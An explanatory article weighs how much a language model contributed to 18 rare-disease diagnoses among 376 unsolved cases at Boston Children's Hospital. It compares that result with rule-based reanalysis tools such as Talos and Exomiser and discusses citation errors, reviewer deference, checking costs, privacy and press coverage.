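One explanation for the diagnoses is that knowledge of disease genes had grown since the earlier analyses. Any method that consults an up-to-date list of these genes can benefit from that knowledge, so a language model has no special advantage in this respect.

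The team also put each patient's symptoms, family data and variants into one packet, which would help a human analyst or an older program as well. An old file can be missing a lot of clinical information. In *Partially automated whole-genome sequencing reanalysis of previously undiagnosed pediatric patients*, James, Clark and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed the genomes of 48 seriously ill children at least a year after the first analysis. Software that read the children's medical records found a median of 79 new clinical features per child.

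The third explanation is the model's reasoning, and it is the only one that requires a language model. This reasoning includes judging that a gene fits despite an odd symptom, and connecting a run of poor-quality data with a child's heart defect.

When asked about this at the OpenAI event, Suyash Shringarpure said the data work was important, but didn't say how much it contributed compared with the model's reasoning. He didn't remember whether the team had tested other models, only that they had used the best one at the time. Nobody at the event mentioned running the older gene-ranking programs on the same cases. So the best available evidence comes from other projects, which reanalysed other patients without a language model.

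### What reanalysis finds without a language model

The simplest method is to look up every variant in a database of known harmful ones. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* reports that the European project Solve-RD tried this on 4,411 unsolved cases. The search returned an average of 1.45 variants per case for experts to review, and 120 patients (2.7%) got a diagnosis. That rate is more than half of the Boston study's 4.8%.

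Solve-RD later did a much fuller reanalysis of 6,004 families, involving more than 300 clinicians and scientists. Laurie and colleagues report that it led to diagnoses in 506 families (8.4%). Meanwhile, local experts who kept working on their own patients diagnosed another 249.

The researchers also asked why earlier analyses had missed the variants. Of the 461 small variants that explained a patient's disease, 67 were in genes that were added to OMIM after the project began. Another 117 had a new or changed ClinVar entry. Another 70 were already graded pathogenic in ClinVar, but the earlier analysts had decided that the patient's symptoms didn't match well enough. The remaining 207 weren't in ClinVar, and the project's experts classified them as harmful.

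The first two groups, 184 variants or 40%, seem to have been found because of newer knowledge. The 70 rejected variants are more relevant here, because the information was available but the analyst's judgement stood in the way. A model with broad knowledge of how much a disease can vary might help with those, though Solve-RD's experts found them without one.

Talos is a more automated approach that uses no language model. Researchers in Australia and the United States built the free program with Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Talos*, the program checks a patient's stored variants against two constantly changing public resources: ClinVar, and PanelApp Australia, a list of disease genes and how each disease is inherited. It then applies fixed rules about rarity, inheritance and predicted damage. On later runs, it shows analysts only the variants whose evidence has changed since the previous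 run.

*Automated reanalysis of genomic data for rare disease diagnostics at scale* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports that running Talos on data from 4,735 undiagnosed people led to 241 diagnoses, a yield of 5.1%. New links between genes and diseases accounted for 78 of these, new evidence about variants for 54, and better analysis for 109. The last group included cases where the first test hadn't covered deletions and duplications, or where the search had included too few genes. Accredited laboratories confirmed every variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, as in Boston.

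A set of rules got a slightly higher yield on more than 12 times as many people, in results that came out the same month as the Boston study. Of all the results, this one probably most weakens the case for crediting the 18 diagnoses to the model's reasoning.

Other programmes have diagnosed a smaller share of patients. Vestito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient reinterpretation of rare disease cases using Exomiser* that reanalysis diagnosed 463 of 24,015 unsolved patients (2%) in Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project. A separate programme at Boston Children's, which ranks variants with a small neural network trained on earlier laboratory reports, found candidates in 42 of 2,144 patients. According to Rockowitz and colleagues, the patients' doctors considered 33 of them likely to be the cause, which is 1.5% of all patients. James and colleagues diagnosed two of their 48 children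 (4.2%), but the interval, from 0.5 to 14.3%, is wide enough to include the rate of almost any of these programmes.

Segal and colleagues report the largest increase, 43%, but they measure it against the number of patients already diagnosed. Routine exome tests at St George's Hospital in London had diagnosed seven of 20 patients, and Segal and colleagues count three more diagnoses after reanalysis with a program called SimulConsult. Those three are 23% of the 13 unsolved patients, which is the measure the Boston study uses. The hospital had also found two of the three through its own further work, and the program ranked the genes in those two cases first when given the data. Only the third, a deletion in the muscle gene *CAPN3*, came from the program's suggestion of what to test next. Segal works for the company that makes the program.

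| Reanalysis | Unsolved cases | Earlier review | New diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston study, o3 Deep Research | 376 | Often several pipelines and specialist teams | 18 (4.8%) |
| Solve-RD (Laurie and colleagues) | 6,004 families | Local diagnostic or research analysis | 506 (8.4%) |
| Talos (Microsoft) | 4,735 | Research studies or one diagnostic laboratory | 241 (5.1%) |
| 100,000 Genomes Project (Vestito and colleagues) | 24,015 | Search of known disease genes | 463 (2%) |
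| Boston Children's programme (Rockowitz and colleagues) | 2,144 | Mostly a clinical test that reported no variant | 33 (1.5%), in the doctors' judgement |
| Partly automated review (James and colleagues) | 48 | Manual genome analysis | 2 (4.2%) |
| St George's (Segal and colleagues) | 13 | Routine exome analysis | 3 (23%) |

*Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* cites a meta-analysis of 29 reanalysis studies that found an average yield of 10%, with an interval of 6 to 13%. OpenAI argues that the higher yields usually come from studies with new cases or well-known disorders, and that heavily reviewed cases give single-digit gains. That is plausible, and it would make the 4.8% yield in OpenAI's study with Boston Children's Hospital ordinary for hard cases.

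### Why the yields can't be ranked

In the last column of the table, Solve-RD has a higher yield than Talos, and Talos has a higher yield than the model. These differences don't reliably rank the methods, because yield depends at least as much on the patients as on the method.

The mix of diseases is the easiest difference to correct for. More than half of the Boston cases were sudden deaths, which Solve-RD didn't include. Solve-RD diagnosed 8.5% of its neurodevelopmental group and 6.3% of its neuromuscular group, close to the 10.0% and 6.6% diagnosed in similar Boston groups. At Solve-RD's rates, the 161 Boston patients in these two groups would have received about 12 diagnoses, compared with the 14 the Boston team made.

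Including the local experts' diagnoses raises Solve-RD's yield to 16.3% for the neurodevelopmental group and 9.1% for the neuromuscular group, and raises the expected number of diagnoses for the 161 Boston patients to about 22. However, another institution could have already made up to seven of the 14 Boston diagnoses.

On similar diseases, the model did about as well as a large systematic reanalysis by experts, and less well than that reanalysis plus years of local investigation. Even this comparison is rough, because the patients also differed in how thoroughly people had searched for a diagnosis before. A case that remains unsolved after three pipelines and a specialist meeting is harder than one that a single laboratory has read once, and a method that solves the same share of harder cases is better.

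A long gap since the last review, however, gives any method more to find. Over 29 monthly cycles of Talos, 92% of the diagnoses came on a group's first pass. After that, it returned about one new variant per 200 cases, because it had used up the backlog and a month brings little new knowledge. The Boston center had 10 to 15 years of accumulated cases, so any competent method that got to them first would have had the same advantage.

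The projects also had different data. Most people in the Talos group had no parents' DNA on file, while most of the Boston cases did. But Solve-RD searched systematically for large deletions, repeat expansions and other unusual variants, which the Boston team didn't do. Solve-RD solved 87 of its 506 families that way, so the same model might have found more diagnoses in Boston with better input.

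Laurie and colleagues checked whether the systematic analysis would have found the same variant in 147 of the diagnoses that local experts had made on their own. It would have done so for 114 (78%). This check would have been very useful in Boston, but nobody has published a comparable figure for the 18 diagnoses there.

### Which of the 18 could a set of rules have found?

Without that check, we can only guess from the published case details. Several of the rediscovered variants were already classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic in public databases. Talos looks for such variants, so it would probably have flagged most of them. It would probably have flagged most of Brownstein's "no-brainers" too.

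It is less clear whether existing software would have found the diagnosis for the patient with variants in *LAMA2* and *FOXP1*. A program that checks one gene at a time can still flag both, but an analyst would then have to notice that each explains a different part of the illness. Ordinary reanalysis does find such patients. Solve-RD's 506 diagnoses included four people with two separate diseases and one whose disease required damage in two genes.

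Rule-based filtering might or might not have found Kyra's frameshift in *HSPB8*. It is a rare variant that disrupts a known disease gene, and rules usually work well for variants of that kind. But a rule may discard it if the gene list links *HSPB8* only to the nerve disease, or if frameshifts near the end of a gene are ranked as less damaging.

The 22q11.2 deletion is the strongest example in the model's favor because it wasn't in the variant table, so no rule that filters listed variants could have flagged it. Talos can handle large deletions only after other software has detected them and added them to its input, so the model may have made up for a missing step in the pipeline.

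The vitiligo hypothesis is well beyond what these programs do, though it isn't among the 18 diagnoses. A persistent analyst using up-to-date rules would probably have found a good share of the 18, perhaps more than half, but this is a guess based on the handful of cases described.

### How Exomiser ranks genes

Talos returns only a short list of candidates. The more common kind of software ranks the candidates instead. Diagnostic laboratories and Britain's Genomic Medicine Service use Exomiser, the best-known example.

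In the case of the ten-year-old girl with weakness and foot drop, Exomiser first removes variants that are too common or don't fit any plausible pattern of inheritance. It then scores each remaining variant from 0 to 1 based on how rare it is and how much damage it probably does.

Separately, the program scores each gene on how well the girl's HPO terms match the features recorded for that gene's disease. The terms form a hierarchy, from broad ones such as "abnormality of the muscles" to narrow ones such as "foot drop", so two terms can partly match if they share a branch. Rare, specific features count for more than common ones. When no human disease is known for a gene, the program can compare the girl's features with those of mice or fish that lack the gene, or with diseases of genes whose proteins work with that gene's protein.

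Exomiser then combines the two scores and ranks the genes. In a made-up example, a gene with a variant score of 0.95 and a symptom score of 0.2 would rank below one with scores of 0.85 and 0.9, because a badly damaged gene unrelated to weakness is probably not the cause.

All of this depends on what curators have entered in the databases. *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* tested Exomiser on patients with known diagnoses. Exomiser ranked the right variant outside the top five in only 4% of them, placing it between 7th and 42nd, generally because the disease records were incomplete or wrong.

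A model that reads papers directly has its clearest advantage when a finding hasn't yet reached the databases, because curators take time to catch up with journals. Of the Talos diagnoses that rested on a new link between a gene and a disease, 59% involved a link that OMIM hadn't yet recorded when Talos found it. PanelApp Australia had recorded those links, which is why Talos uses it. A proposed cause of vitiligo, published around 2000 under an old gene name, may never enter any such database.

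Talos and Exomiser found about the same number of the known diagnoses when analysts could go through Exomiser's whole list. Talos did significantly better when analysts could check only the top five candidates, or only the top one. The two programs also selected different variants, so Microsoft recommends using both. A language model that does no better than either program could still be useful if it finds diagnoses in different patients.

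### A benchmark on symptoms alone

One large study did compare language models directly with Exomiser, and Exomiser performed better. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) tested both on 5,213 published case reports covering 378 genetic diseases. They turned each patient's age, sex and HPO terms into a short description and asked seven models for a ranked list of possible diseases. They gave Exomiser the same HPO terms.

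| Correct disease | Exomiser | Best language model (o1-preview) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| In the top three | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| In the top ten | 58.5% | 36.8% |

The models were OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and three models specialised for medicine: Meditron-70B, Meditron3-70B and Medfound-176B. The medical models did worse than all the general models, and Medfound almost never got a case right.

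Reese and colleagues took some care to score the answers fairly. Human graders often disagree about whether an answer such as "peripartum cardiomyopathy" is close enough to the correct diagnosis, so they used software to match each answer to a standard catalogue of diseases. The software also accepted a disease's general name when the exact genetic subtype couldn't be determined from symptoms. But five of them had also worked on the Exomiser reanalysis of the 100,000 Genomes Project, and Exomiser's disease records may draw on some of the same case reports as the test. The language models may also have been trained on those reports, so it's hard to say whether Exomiser or the language models had the unfair advantage.

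More importantly for the Boston study, the benchmark set a different task. It gave neither side any genetic data. A model had to pick one disease out of thousands from a list of symptoms, which is often impossible even in principle because many diseases look alike. In Boston the model also had the variant table, which limits the possibilities to genes where the patient has an unusual variant. For the girl with foot drop, the model had to find which of her several hundred genes with unusual variants was weakening her feet, instead of choosing among all the diseases that can do this.

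The models were also older than o3 Deep Research, and Reese and colleagues prompted them without a literature search. The newest OpenAI model in the test dates from September 2024, so the 23.6% is a poor guide to what a current model would score.

The choice of test cases also matters a lot. Nguyen and colleagues pooled 15 studies of language models on rare diseases and found that models put the right disease first in 21.7% of cases in the collection Reese and colleagues used, but in 52.0% of cases in RareBench, another popular collection. That gap is bigger than any they found between types of model. Just over half of the diseases in the collection Reese and colleagues used affect fewer than one person in a million, compared with 29% in RareBench. Nguyen and colleagues rated every result in the analysis as at high risk of bias, usually because the models' training data could have included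 the test cases.

### Using both kinds of software together

If older programs are good at sorting variants and language models are good at reading, it makes sense to combine them. Several groups have built systems in which a conventional program shortens the list and a language model reorders what is left.

*aiDIVA*, from the University of Tübingen, is one of these, and its developers published results with and without the language model on the same patients, a comparison the Boston study lacks. In 2,890 solved cases, the conventional part of *aiDIVA* had ranked the right variant among its top ten candidates. GPT-4o then received those ten genes with the patient's HPO terms, age and sex, and chose three.

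In 362 of these cases, the conventional ranking had put the right variant below third place. GPT-4o moved the gene into its top three in 299 of them, or 83%. But in 193 of the other 2,528 cases, where the right variant was already in the top three, GPT-4o dropped the right gene from the top three. The net gain of 106 cases raised the share with the right answer in the top three from 87.5% to 91.1%.

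So the language model helped, but by less than the 83% suggests, and it lost some easy cases. Some of those losses were avoidable. GPT-4o recovered 79 of the 193 dropped cases when the developers told it how strongly each variant was likely to affect the gene, compared with 53 when they just repeated the original question. Combining both rankings, as the final version of *aiDIVA* does, can also keep much of the gain while losing fewer easy cases.

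This is the closest thing to a measurement of what a language model adds, but it doesn't measure what o3 Deep Research added in Boston. GPT-4o is an older model, it chose from ten genes rather than hundreds, and conventional analysis could find every patient's diagnosis. Unsolved cases are those left after the easy diagnoses have been made, so the model has fewer correct answers to replace with wrong ones and perhaps more to add.

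Results from DeepRare, a system in which a language model works through a case in several steps and consults outside sources, hint at how much genetic data helps. Nguyen and colleagues report that it ranked the correct disease first in 57.2% of cases when given only symptoms and in 69.1% when also given exome data. Its symptom-only scores ranged from 29% to 73% across different collections of cases, so the 12-point gain from adding exome data is more informative than either score alone.

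### A comparison with clinicians

A study from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for patients whom other specialists have failed to diagnose, did compare language models with clinicians. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, researchers took 90 of its patients in the network who were eventually diagnosed, after a median search of 7.6 years. They gave two models the summary that doctors had written when each patient entered the programme. ChatGPT-4o included the exact diagnosis in its list of possibilities for 12 patients (13.3%), and Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, did so for nine (10.0%). The clinicians who originally reviewed the cases had included it for five (5.6%).

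The models did better than the clinicians, but the comparison has the same flaw as the one in Boston. The clinicians reviewed the patients years before the models existed, in some cases before 2017. Some of the diseases may have been barely known then, and some of the patients may even have appeared in published case reports by the time the models were trained. A fairer test would give the same summaries to clinicians today.

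The difference also rests on seven patients for ChatGPT and four for Llama. Two doctors judged whether each answer was right, and a third settled any disagreements, so the scoring seems sound.

### A trial that would isolate the model's contribution

OpenAI calls for prospective studies at several hospitals that compare reanalysis using a language model with standard practice. These studies would be worth doing, but standard practice is a weak comparison because most patients get no reanalysis at all. A trial against it would mainly show that reanalysis is better than no reanalysis, which geneticists already know.

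The tougher comparison is with the best existing software, run on the same data. Some laboratories already use such software routinely. VCGS, an Australian laboratory, tells doctors in *Automated reanalysis using Talos* that every month it reanalyses the data of all its eligible undiagnosed patients since 2019.

A good trial could start with a large set of unsolved cases. The researchers would ask every family and referring hospital whether somebody had already made a diagnosis, and remove the cases where somebody had. They would then update each patient's HPO terms and rebuild the variant table with current software, including large deletions. Talos, Exomiser, the language model and a human analyst with a fixed number of hours would each receive the same data and could propose, say, three candidates. Because all of them would use the same combined data, access to better data couldn't explain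 differences in their results. Any diagnoses Talos made from new database entries would show how many cases newer knowledge could solve without a language model.

The reviewers shouldn't know where a candidate came from. This is hard to arrange because the Boston team was also testing the model's written argument, and a page of fluent prose would reveal where it came from. One solution is to have somebody rewrite every proposal in the same format, listing only the gene, the variant and the supporting papers. That tests whether the model finds the right gene, but not whether its explanation helps people recognise it. To test that, the researchers would have to randomly assign cases to be reviewed with or without the explanation.

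Exomiser's results depend on how people set it up, so a trial that ran it with poor settings would make the model look better than it is. *An optimized variant prioritization process for rare disease diagnostics* (2025) gives recommended settings.

The trial would have to be larger than the Boston study. Suppose the model solves 5% of cases and existing software solves 3%, including 2% that both solve. In 376 cases, the model alone would solve about 11 and the software alone about four, a difference that chance could easily produce. Running both methods on every case would require roughly 800 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Randomly assigning each case to one method would require about 3,000. The Manton Center's backlog of perhaps 2,000 undiagnosed families is big enough for the first design.

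A cheaper first step would be to run Talos and Exomiser on the 376 cases the model has already analyzed. The test would have to include all 376, because running only the 18 that the model diagnosed would not reveal any diagnosis that the software can make and the model missed. The programs would also need versions of ClinVar and the gene lists from the time of the model's run, because laboratories may since have added the 18 diagnoses to the databases the software searches.

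## What mistakes can this workflow make, and what does checking cost?

A fair trial would also have to count the model's failures. The Boston researchers reported the 18 cases in which a lead led to a diagnosis, but OpenAI says they did not measure how much work the false leads caused. OpenAI also acknowledges that language models can misread context or give plausible explanations that fail on closer inspection. A false lead wastes reviewers' time and might, at worst, result in a wrong diagnosis. The model can also miss the true cause, leaving the family without an answer and nobody aware that the model missed it.

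### Explanations that fall apart

After filtering, the table for the ten-year-old girl with weakness and foot drop still lists variants in hundreds of genes, and a few will seem to fit her symptoms by chance. The model is instructed to give the most plausible explanation, so it may well give one even when the true cause isn't in the table.

Suppose the workflow proposes a gene linked to childhood weakness as the cause of a girl's illness and cites a paper about three affected children. The argument seems convincing, but a reviewer who reads the paper finds that all three children had variants that destroyed the protein, while the girl's variant changes one amino acid and may have no effect.

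The reviewer can catch this only if the citations lead to the right evidence. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked 4,121 links from OpenAI's deep research tool, which is probably closely related to the version used in the study. About 10% didn't open. Most of those pages had once existed, but 3.5% of all the links had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so the tool had probably invented them. At 41 links per answer, that is one or two invented links in each. The questions covered finance, science and technology, so the rate for genetics could be different. Rao and colleagues also tested three other models, for which 5.3% to 17.4% of the links in medicine and healthcare were broken.

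A real paper that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than a dead link, and it seems to be a more common problem. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations that three open-weight models gave in answers to biomedical research questions. Only 37% fully supported the claim, and another 47% supported part of it. The remaining 16% were the wrong paper, or 11% according to a second AI grader. The study detected no relationship between wrong papers and how well grounded the rest of the answer was, so a reviewer can't assume that a good argument has good citations. o3 Deep Research is a different model and may do better.

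*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that as deep research agents searched more, their citations became less accurate, although the links still worked and looked relevant. The model's long search turned up a useful old paper in the vitiligo case, but long searches in other cases may have produced more claims that the cited papers didn't fully support.

Even with the right paper, a model can misread the result. In *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini read papers reporting laboratory experiments on particular variants and judged what the results meant. It was 96% accurate overall, but its specificity was 0.83, so it got about one in six negative examples wrong. The high overall score suggests that most examples were positive. A reviewer of unsolved cases will see far more harmless variants, so errors on negative examples matter more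 there.

The model can also make a good case for a variant that isn't real. The prompt's warning about low sequencing depth should prevent many of these mistakes, and a clinical laboratory can confirm whether the variant is real by testing the DNA again. But for a child who died years ago, the laboratory can do this only if someone stored a blood or tissue sample.

### Causes the model never sees

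If a filter has removed the responsible variant, the model will either find no explanation or propose a wrong one. Removing the filter isn't a simple solution. *aiDIVA* warns that putting all of a patient's protein-coding variants into a prompt often makes a language model perform worse, because the irrelevant variants distract it.

Some variants never reach the filter, because the standard software doesn't detect them. OpenAI names four kinds that the researchers did not systematically evaluate.

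Structural variants are changes of at least 50 bases. *Detecting pathogenic structural variation in families with undiagnosed rare disease* lists deletions, duplications, insertions, inversions (a piece of DNA turned around) and translocations (a piece moved elsewhere). A short read of about 150 bases often can't show where a large rearrangement begins and ends, especially in repetitive DNA.

Repeat expansions are hard to measure for a similar reason. In the most common form of myotonic dystrophy, a three-base sequence can repeat more than 1,000 times in a row, compared with up to about 35 times in healthy people. A thousand repeats are 3,000 bases long, or 20 times the length of a short read. Fragile X syndrome and Friedreich's ataxia are also usually caused by repeat expansions, according to *Long-Read Sequencing and Structural Variant Detection*.

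Deep-intronic variants lie far inside introns, the parts of a gene that the cell cuts out of the RNA copy before making a protein. Such a variant can make the cell keep a piece of an intron, which usually ruins the protein. Exome sequencing doesn't cover most of these positions. *Genome sequencing reveals the impact of pseudoexons in rare genetic disease* reports five diagnoses based on deep-intronic variants. In all five, software that predicts such effects had given an inconclusive score, and the researchers needed RNA from the patient to show what the variant did.

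In mosaicism, only some of a person's cells carry the variant, because it arose after conception. If 20% of the cells have it on one of their two copies of the gene, only about six of 60 reads will show it. This looks a lot like a sequencing error, so a model told to distrust weakly supported variants might dismiss it. The variant may also be missing from the blood but present in the brain or muscle.

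Other studies give some idea of how many diagnoses these gaps could cause the workflow to miss. In *Yield of Long-Read Genome Sequencing for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Pitsava, Bluske and colleagues (2026) used long reads on 107 cases that short-read genomes had left unsolved. They made 13 diagnoses, but only five (4.7% of the cases) required long reads. Better analysis of short-read data could have found the other eight.

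The gap may be larger for patients who have had only exome sequencing. *Loss-of-function variants in the CAPN1 activator CD99L2 cause X-linked spastic ataxia* describes 200 patients with movement disorders who had already had exome sequencing. Genome sequencing solved 21 cases (10.5%). Earlier tests had missed the responsible variant in 15 of them, and most of those variants were structural variants or repeat expansions. Movement disorders overlap with the neurological conditions in the Boston study, so some of its 358 cases without a confirmed diagnosis probably have similar causes.

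### Patients from under-represented populations

Searching for a rare variant requires knowing which variants are rare. Large reference databases include far more people of European ancestry than of most other ancestries, so they are less reliable for everyone else.

Suppose one in 200 people in some population carries a harmless variant, and that population makes up 1% of a database. If nobody else has the variant, it will appear in only one in 20,000 people in the database. It may then look suspiciously rare when a patient from that population has it. Using separate frequencies for each population solves this problem if the database includes enough people from the patient's population, but it includes very few from some groups.

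The published literature has the same gap. A model that relies on case reports has fewer reports to find when a patient's variant is known mainly in a rarely studied population. These patients are therefore likely to get more false leads and fewer diagnoses.

Some patients' own records may be worse too. Alexandre White-Brown manages ThinkRare, a Canadian program that searches health records for children who may have a rare disease. White-Brown told Spichak that it would be "naive" to deny that data quality is worse for patients who are not White or who live in rural areas. That comment was about a different tool, but o3 Deep Research also depends on how fully doctors have recorded a patient's symptoms. OpenAI does not report the patients' ancestry or the share diagnosed in each group in its account of the study, so nobody outside the team can check whether the model worked equally well for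 all of them.

### Do experts defer to the model?

Human review protects patients only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the model. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested how well doctors notice when an AI system is wrong.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision, so they could have worked this out.

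Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50. Physicians who thought well of AI were no more likely to follow the labels than those who didn't.

The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used a drug that did nothing. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups, although the correct rating was zero.

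One reason may be that physicians treated fewer of the patients labeled "less sensitive", so they saw fewer of them recover on the drug. Something similar could have happened in Boston, where reviewers could see the model's confidence scores and used them to decide which candidates to review first. If they looked less carefully at candidates with low scores, they would find fewer diagnoses among them, and the scores would seem more trustworthy than they were. The team could test this by reviewing a random sample of low-scored candidates again with the scores hidden.

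The experiment is very different from the Boston team's work, though. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, and nothing about the disease. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI system could be sensible then, and suspect that doctors with research training might question it more. The Boston reviewers were researchers who knew they were testing an experimental method, and they could check the papers and the sequencing data themselves. But Vinas told Spichak that people find it especially hard to learn from evidence when it is poor and uncertain, as it often is in rare disease.

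A written explanation may add to the effect. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions. Laypeople trusted explanations more when they were persuasive, whether or not the explanations were right. This tendency was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training.

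Following AI advice can also be the right choice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images before and after seeing an AI system's advice. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. When they rejected the advice, their final answer was right only 32% of the time.

But that AI system was usually right. In Boston, only 18 of 376 cases ended in a confirmed diagnosis, so most of the model's leading candidates were probably wrong. Reviewers who tended to agree with it would make many more mistakes than the ear specialists did. Reminding reviewers that the model can be wrong might help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that people who received such a warning picked up less of an AI system's bias when they classified tissue samples.

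### What the safeguards catch

The two reviewers, the professional grading criteria and the certified laboratory all protect against false diagnoses. An invented paper or a sequencing error is unlikely to get past all of them.

Two reviewers can make the same mistake if they read the same persuasive argument and see the same score. The laboratory confirms that the patient has the variant, but not that the variant explains the illness. "Likely pathogenic" requires only about 90% certainty, so if all 18 diagnoses rested on variants exactly at that threshold, we would expect one or two to be wrong. Many were probably more certain, so the real number should be lower.

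None of these checks prevents missed diagnoses, and some make them more likely. Reviewers can't confirm a candidate that the model didn't propose, and if they reject a correct one, no laboratory will test it. If the model found 79% of the findable answers among the unsolved neuromuscular cases, as it did among the solved ones, it missed about one diagnosis in addition to the four it found. The true number could well be higher, since unsolved cases are harder.

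### How much checking does one diagnosis take?

The researchers did not measure staff time, cost or the number of false leads, so the following estimate is only an illustration. Alan Beggs mentioned two to six candidates per case at the OpenAI event. At that rate, the 376 cases would produce about 750 to 2,250 candidates, or 42 to 125 for each of the 18 diagnoses. If only the 11 diagnoses that were new to everyone count, the range is 68 to 205 per diagnosis.

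Most of these false leads come from asking for a list. If one of four candidates is right, the other three are wrong, however good the model is. The hundreds of lists with no confirmed answer are a larger problem.

The model takes little time by comparison. The researchers told Anthony that it took about six to ten minutes per case, which adds up to 38 to 63 hours for the whole study. Several cases can also run at once.

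People's time is harder to estimate. *Balancing automation and expertise*, a British study of AI-assisted sequencing in lupus, assumes that an analyst needs 5 minutes per variant when software has gathered the evidence, and 10 to 15 minutes without that help. If two people had each spent 5 to 15 minutes on every Boston candidate, the review would have taken about 125 to 1,130 hours, or 7 to 63 hours per diagnosis. At the British salaries in that study, this would cost very roughly £3,000 to £33,000 in total.

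The real figure could fall outside this range because reviewers can reject some candidates in seconds, may never have reached those with low scores, and can spend hours on a promising one. The estimate also leaves out data preparation, laboratory tests and genetic counseling. Even so, 1,130 hours is only three hours per case, and Brownstein sometimes spends that long on a single variant that turns out to be wrong. Checking the model's candidates therefore looks manageable for a specialist center, even if nearly all of them fail.

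A stricter system produces far fewer false leads. In the separate reanalysis programme at Boston Children's, the patients' doctors found almost four in five candidates convincing, but the programme produced candidates for only 2% of patients. Rockowitz and colleagues expect a more sensitive version to flag many more patients, which would probably also produce more false leads.

### Can genomic data be anonymous?

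Researchers also risk patients' privacy when they give patient data to a model. OpenAI says the study used de-identified information and that no protected health information left approved environments. Brownstein told Anthony that privacy protections are central to using this kind of technology.

De-identification normally means removing details such as names, addresses and exact dates. It can't make a genome anonymous in the same way, because everyone's DNA is unique, except for identical twins. In 2018, California police identified a serial killer through distant relatives whose DNA data were in genealogy databases.

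Those searches rely mainly on common variants, most of which the Boston team had filtered out. But the rare variants that remained are more distinctive, so someone who already had a patient's genetic data from another source could match it to the table with only a handful of them. If researchers have published only about 60 cases of a disease, someone who knows the family may also be able to identify the patient from their age, sex and list of symptoms. Most of the tables also contained data from both parents, so a leak would affect them too.

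The model's literature searches could also expose patient information. A search that combines an exact variant with a child's unusual symptoms could reveal both to whoever runs the search service. OpenAI doesn't describe what the searches contained or who could see them. A hospital could reduce this risk by having the model search a copy of the literature on the hospital's own computers, but the copy would need frequent updates because the newest papers often help solve old cases.

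## How was the study received, and should patients try this themselves?

News coverage of the study was mostly enthusiastic, but several headlines mentioned the 18 diagnoses without the 376 cases. The Independent's headline described 18 children whose illnesses had stumped doctors and added that "AI gave them answers". WOAY, a local station, ran a version of an ABC News item under the headline *Researchers utilize AI to help diagnose 18 children*. That headline also omits the 376 cases, though the article reports that the approach helped in about one in 20.

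One strong supporter of AI complained that The Independent had hyped the study's result. Neil Pakenham-Walsh, who coordinates the health forum Healthcare Information For All (HIFA), shared the newspaper's story there on 23 June. When another member, Najeeb Al-Shorbaji, asked for the full citation, Pakenham-Walsh looked up the paper and saw in its abstract that the 18 diagnoses came from 376 cases. He wrote that "18/376 is not so impressive as 18/18."

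The complaint is fair, because a family that reads only about the 18 diagnoses can't tell that about one case in 21 was diagnosed. But solving all 376 cases was never realistic, because specialists had already failed to solve any of them.

Anthony made a different slip by writing that the researchers used "a newly developed AI model". OpenAI had released its deep research tool in February 2025, more than a year before the paper came out. The team contributed the prompt and the workflow around the model. The model itself was available to the public, but a reader who thinks the hospital has a special new one will assume that nobody else can try this.

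Some headlines also credited the model with the diagnoses. TechBriefly's headline said that o3 had diagnosed 18 rare diseases, although the article describes the model as an aid for clinicians and researchers. Other outlets were more careful. TechInformed mentioned the 376 cases in its first sentence and said the study's limits were as important as its yield.

### What outside geneticists think

Geneticists who didn't work on the study have mostly commented on AI tools in general. The clinical geneticist Xiao Peng told The Wall Street Journal that the tools search faster and more widely than people can, but still make mistakes and are better at producing leads than diagnoses.

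In a set of slides called *AI and Genomics*, the clinical geneticist Nephi Walton warns that a language model "can be so convincing you second guess your own knowledge". He still wants doctors to have the same tools as their patients, because otherwise they will miss diagnoses and lose patients' confidence.

The most substantial response to the study itself is an editorial in *NEJM AI* by Samuel Finlayson and Heidi Rehm, *When Genomic Reanalysis Leaves the Laboratory*. Rehm, a geneticist at Massachusetts General Hospital, co-wrote the ACMG/AMP criteria that the Boston team used to grade variants. Finlayson and Rehm discuss patients who will run this kind of analysis on their own data, and they expect the practice to spread whether or not geneticists endorse it. If a general-purpose AI product can lead to diagnoses in old cases, patients don't have to wait for a hospital to offer the service.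 The National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC), the American professional body, summarises their argument in NSGC Perspectives' *AI/ML in Genomics and Genetic Counseling*.

Finlayson and Rehm therefore propose ways to make the practice safer instead of trying to stop it. They want privacy protection, voluntary data sharing and accredited interpretation of what the AI finds.

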